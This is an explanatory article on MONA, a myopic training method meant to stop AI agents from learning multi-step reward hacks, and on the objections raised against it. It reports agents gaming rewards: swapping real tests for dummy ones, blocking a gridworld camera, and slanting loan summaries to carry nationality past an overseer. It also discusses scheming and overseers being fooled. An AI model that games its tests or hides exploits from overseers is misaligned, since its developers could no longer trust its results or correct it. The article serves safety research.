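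Agents can also fit an exploit into a single step. For example, in the Kubernetes attempt from *SWE-Marathon*, one script could have emptied the real tests and added the dummy ones. If a step is one script, MONA gives the agent no reason to spread the exploit over several steps, but the agent still has a reason to make the script look harmless.

Developers therefore have to choose the step size carefully. Lindner recommended the longest step in which the model couldn't cause catastrophic harm or set up a plan that people couldn't undo. For a research agent, this might mean judging its approach after an hour instead of its result after a day. Farquhar and colleagues expect that systems far more capable than people might need very short steps, but they don't know how short.

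The case for accepting single-step exploits assumes that people can evaluate single actions more easily than long sequences, and that single-step exploits usually do less damage. Farquhar and colleagues state both assumptions in their announcement of the paper. Both are reasonable for small steps, but a single command can still delete a database, and a longer step gives the agent more room to hide things.

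A capable model might also plan a long exploit in its own reasoning, whatever its training horizon. The same announcement describes an agent that thinks about its goals and then takes one action that commits its future selves to pursuing them. Those goals might differ from the rewards used to train it. One reader compared MONA to an economic model in which each generation looks after its own interests but can try to limit the next generation's choices.

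MONA gives the agent no incentive to carry out multi-step exploits, but it doesn't necessarily remove an existing tendency to do so. In the gridworld, MONA did retrain a network that had always blocked the camera, but that network was small and the overseer's forecasts were perfect. A large language model starts with planning habits learned from human text and earlier training, and an imperfect overseer may not recognise the actions that come from them.

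The overseer's approval might even encourage such habits. In *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that training a model to pursue long-term goals makes it more likely to develop goals that extend beyond the training episode, and that such goals could motivate it to deceive its trainers. His argument covers training on short episodes if the aim is to induce long-term optimization. MONA fits that description because the overseer approves actions for their long-term usefulness.

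### Ngo's objections to myopic training

In *Arguments against myopic training* (2020), the AI researcher Richard Ngo questioned whether short-sighted training makes an agent safer at all. To approve of an action, an overseer usually has to predict where it will lead. If the overseer mistakes a bad outcome for a good one, training will reward the first steps towards it.

Filan recalled an example from the post in which an AI system writes a book. After reading the first paragraph, the overseer imagines the finished book, which is pro-AI propaganda, but approves anyway because the propaganda is convincing or the book would sell well. Each paragraph earns approval when the system writes it, so the system can complete the plan even if training never passes later rewards back to earlier paragraphs.

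Ngo also showed that any approval function can be turned into a reward for ordinary RL. Write M(s, a) for the approval given to action a in situation s, and let s′ be the next situation. The new reward is

R(s, a) = M(s, a) − γ × (highest approval available in s′)

A far-sighted agent values an action at its reward plus γ times the value of the next situation. If that value equals the highest approval available there, the last term cancels and the action is worth exactly M(s, a), so the far-sighted agent prefers the same actions as the myopic one. Approval good enough to make a myopic agent behave well can then do the same for a far-sighted one, and a short horizon doesn't fix bad approval.

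This is correct, but it doesn't tell us which kind of feedback people can give reliably. The argument for MONA depends on errors in feedback spreading less far than they do under ordinary RL. Suppose the street cleaner's employer mistakenly pays her on Tuesday for litter she tipped out herself. Under ordinary RL, that one mistake also rewards her for tipping out the bins on Monday. Under MONA, a mistaken approval on Tuesday affects only what she does on Tuesday, unless Monday's overseer also makes a mistake.

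Lindner accepted that a policy like the propaganda-writing one could be optimal under myopic training. He argued that an agent is unlikely to learn it, because training improves the agent in small steps and each step would have to earn more approval than the honest alternative. Filan answered with an admittedly unrealistic story in which an AI system that makes chemicals stumbles on one that leaves the overseer slightly woozy and content. The overseer expects to feel good about the results and approves, which encourages stronger versions. Lindner's only objection was that this case is improbable. He said the future reward had leaked into the approval.

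The two of them then worked out when an overseer's foresight becomes dangerous. A supervisor who doesn't know why the street cleaner is tipping out the bins sees only a mess and disapproves. One who understands the scheme also disapproves. But a supervisor who has a reliable forecast that Monday's work will lead to forty full bags on Tuesday, and doesn't know how, may well approve. An overseer can therefore become less safe if its predictions improve faster than its understanding of how the results come about.

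Lindner thought this combination would be uncommon, although he agreed that a prediction market could produce it. Filan suggested that an agent could also set up a company or another program. The overseer might correctly expect that company or program to reach its target without being able to foresee its methods. Such actions are hard to forbid because even asking someone for help sets another optimizer to work.

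### An outer loop that looks further ahead

Long-term incentives can also return through a part of training that people don't usually associate with the agent's horizon. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike studied this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020). They built a game in which cooperating with its future self lowers an agent's reward for the current step and raises its reward for the next one, so a learner that counts only immediate reward should never cooperate.

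The researchers then added population-based training, a common method that trains several learners in parallel and periodically replaces the weaker ones with altered copies of the better ones. With this outer loop, myopic learners began to cooperate.

Suppose cooperating lowers the current reward by 1 unit and raises the next reward by 3. Each update counts only the current reward, so it favours refusing. Over 100 steps, however, a learner that always cooperates collects 197 units, while one that always refuses collects none. An outer loop that compares these totals will copy the cooperator. Cooperation is harmless in this game, but the same selection would also favour a cleaner that tips out the bins to earn more reward for clearing up the mess.

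Krueger and colleagues were able to reduce the effect by moving learners between copies of the environment, so that a learner didn't benefit from its own earlier choices. Moving an agent this way would be harder if it had to finish a long project.

Developers create a small outer optimization loop if they train ten MONA agents and keep the one with the highest total reward, or if they adjust the training settings until that total goes up. Farquhar and colleagues say they chose settings that worked for both methods and did not tune them to a specific quantity, which limits the problem in their experiments. A company under pressure to improve a visible score would find it harder to show the same restraint.

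### When approval depends on what happened

The most reliable way to find out whether an action was useful is to wait and see what happens, but MONA rules this out because it would bring later rewards back into the calculation. Farquhar and colleagues list several ways to produce approval, roughly from safest to least safe.

| How the overseer produces approval | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Predicts how it would finish the task itself after this action | Rejects useful actions that it couldn't follow up |
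| Predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues | May misjudge an action that looks useful |
| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | May learn that the reward will be high without learning why |
| Finishes the task itself and uses the reward it gets | The agent can steer the overseer into completing an exploit |
| Lets the agent finish in a simulator and uses the reward | Exploits that work in the simulator earn approval |
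| Lets the agent finish in the real environment and uses the reward | Becomes the same as ordinary RL |

They tested a version of the fourth method on the loan task. After the agent wrote its summary, a frozen model read it and decided on the loan, and the reward for that decision became the approval for the summary. Training still optimized one step at a time. The agent also had no reason to coordinate with its own later decisions, because a different model supplied the approval.

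The agent nevertheless learned to slant its summaries. It conveyed nationality by making the text sound more positive or negative, and the frozen model's decisions followed the tone. When the researchers switched the applicants' nationality, the agent's own loan decisions changed too. The incentive to slant was strong, since rough estimates from the main experiment suggest that it would more than double the approval.

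Judging by Farquhar and colleagues' own comparison with a frozen reader, this is the simpler exploit that the ordinary agent learned first, though they present it as the return of multi-step exploits. The result still shows that a one-step horizon fails to prevent exploits when the approval contains a later reward.

In practice, it is hard to separate judging an action from judging its outcome. In the discussion under Farquhar and colleagues' announcement, Shah recommended letting the overseer of a computer-using agent see the immediate result of each action. If the agent clicks the wrong link on a restaurant's website, the overseer can see the mistake and approve of going back. Shah considered this small dependence on outcomes safe. Nobody has measured how much more an overseer could see before exploits returned.

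Heath began to study this range in March 2026, using Camera Dropbox. He replaced the perfect forecasts with two simple statistical models trained on examples of play. One estimated the probability that a move belonged to intended behaviour, and the other estimated the probability that it belonged to an exploit. The approval for a move was the first probability minus the second. He tried optimization horizons of one and four steps, 512 or 2,048 training examples, and different ways of adjusting the probabilities.

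None of the learned overseers led to much camera-blocking. The best one, with a horizon of one step and 512 examples, produced no exploits, but the agent completed the task as intended in only 11.9 per cent of cases. With perfect forecasts, the figure in DeepMind's released data was 99.9 per cent. The agent's true return with the best learned overseer averaged −0.363, while an agent that wandered around until time ran out would score −0.5.

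This is very weak evidence that learned approval is safe. The best run lasted 1,536 training steps, whereas DeepMind's lasted about a million. If each training step is one move in the game, 1,536 steps cover only about 31 full-length episodes, and an agent that can barely push one box into the hole is unlikely to discover how to push in two. Heath gives the same warning and adds that most configurations were run only once.

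The design also gave the overseer an advantage that MONA is supposed to make unnecessary. To train a model to recognise exploits, someone has to label examples of them. A developer who could label them reliably might penalise the exploits instead. The experiment therefore neither shows exploits returning under learned approval nor tests an overseer that hasn't been trained to recognise them.

### The cost of requiring foresight

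If an agent gets credit only for actions that look useful to an overseer, it won't learn strategies the overseer can't appreciate, including good ones. For example, Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would have made it difficult or impossible for AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, to learn its 37th move in the second game. The move looked like a blunder to top players, who understood how good it was only after the game.

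Giving up surprising strategies would have been a pure loss in Go, because the rules define winning perfectly and a surprising strategy that wins is a good one. When the reward may be faulty, people may be unable to tell whether a surprising strategy that scores well is brilliant or an exploit, and MONA gives up both kinds.

Filan, who follows computer Go, doubted that move 37 is the best example. Lee Sedol took the move seriously when he saw it, and commentators soon began to see its point, so a strong human overseer might have approved of it. Some opening moves that Go programs introduced are better examples, because they looked wrong to experts until someone played out about ten more moves. A typical game lasts about 200 moves, so even these might need only modest lookahead.

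Filan proposed measuring the loss directly by training a Go program using approval based on a good amateur's judgement and seeing how far it surpassed that amateur. Farquhar and colleagues' second result guarantees that the program would play at least as well as the amateur if the optimization were perfect, but it doesn't establish how much better the program would play. Lindner was optimistic that the gain could be large, since people can often recognise a good idea they wouldn't have had themselves. He cited his experience advising students on research proposals.

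A commenter on Farquhar and colleagues' announcement suggested telling raters to mark down any leap in the agent's reasoning that they couldn't follow, even a correct one. This would make raters less likely to reward hidden plans, but it would also slow the agent down by making it spell out every step.

Producing approval also takes a lot of resources. Lindner thought it would probably take more than MONA saves by simplifying the training calculation, although he had seen MONA agents discover good first steps more easily. Judging every step in a training run the size of *MACO-RL*'s could require up to 38,400 approvals for one update (256 episodes of up to 150 steps), far more than people could supply. Other AI models would have to give most of the approvals, and the agent would have an incentive to exploit their weaknesses.

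A company that compared agents by the reward they were trained on would also tend to prefer ordinary RL. On the loan task, the MONA agent earned less than half the ordinary agent's reward. It looks better only when someone checks whether the decisions depend on nationality, and MONA is intended for cases where nobody knows what to check for.

### Has anyone used it at scale?

In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA to train the systems of that time. They expected developers to be able to detect and correct exploits before the exploits caused catastrophic harm, and recommended improving monitoring first. They made an exception for cases where even rare, disguised failures would be unacceptable and the developer didn't trust the monitor to catch them all. In the discussion of the announcement, Shah gave the practical reason that there was little serious reward hacking at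 the time, and even less that took multiple steps.

The exploit attempts in *SWE-Marathon* and the attack on Hugging Face have weakened that reason. However, most of the documented exploits were short, so MONA might not have prevented them, and many left traces that a monitor could find. The growing number of exploits is a better reason to use monitoring and sounder tests than to accept MONA's drawbacks on every task.

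Developers already use one form of myopic training widely. Lindner pointed out that companies typically optimize one response at a time when they train chatbots on human preferences, which he described as a kind of MONA. Extending this to agents that work for hours would be a harder test, because such agents have many more opportunities to prepare an exploit and depend much more on the overseer's foresight.

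The original team hoped to produce a realistic demonstration but didn't manage to. Lindner told Filan that the agents available when the project began couldn't explore well enough for multi-step RL to work on harder tasks, and that he expected this to be much easier by 2025. By then, according to a comment under the announcement, the core team had moved on to other work and hoped someone else would take it up. Heath's pilot used the same small board. It is still unclear whether any developer has tried MONA on a large agent, and how much useful work such an agent would lose.
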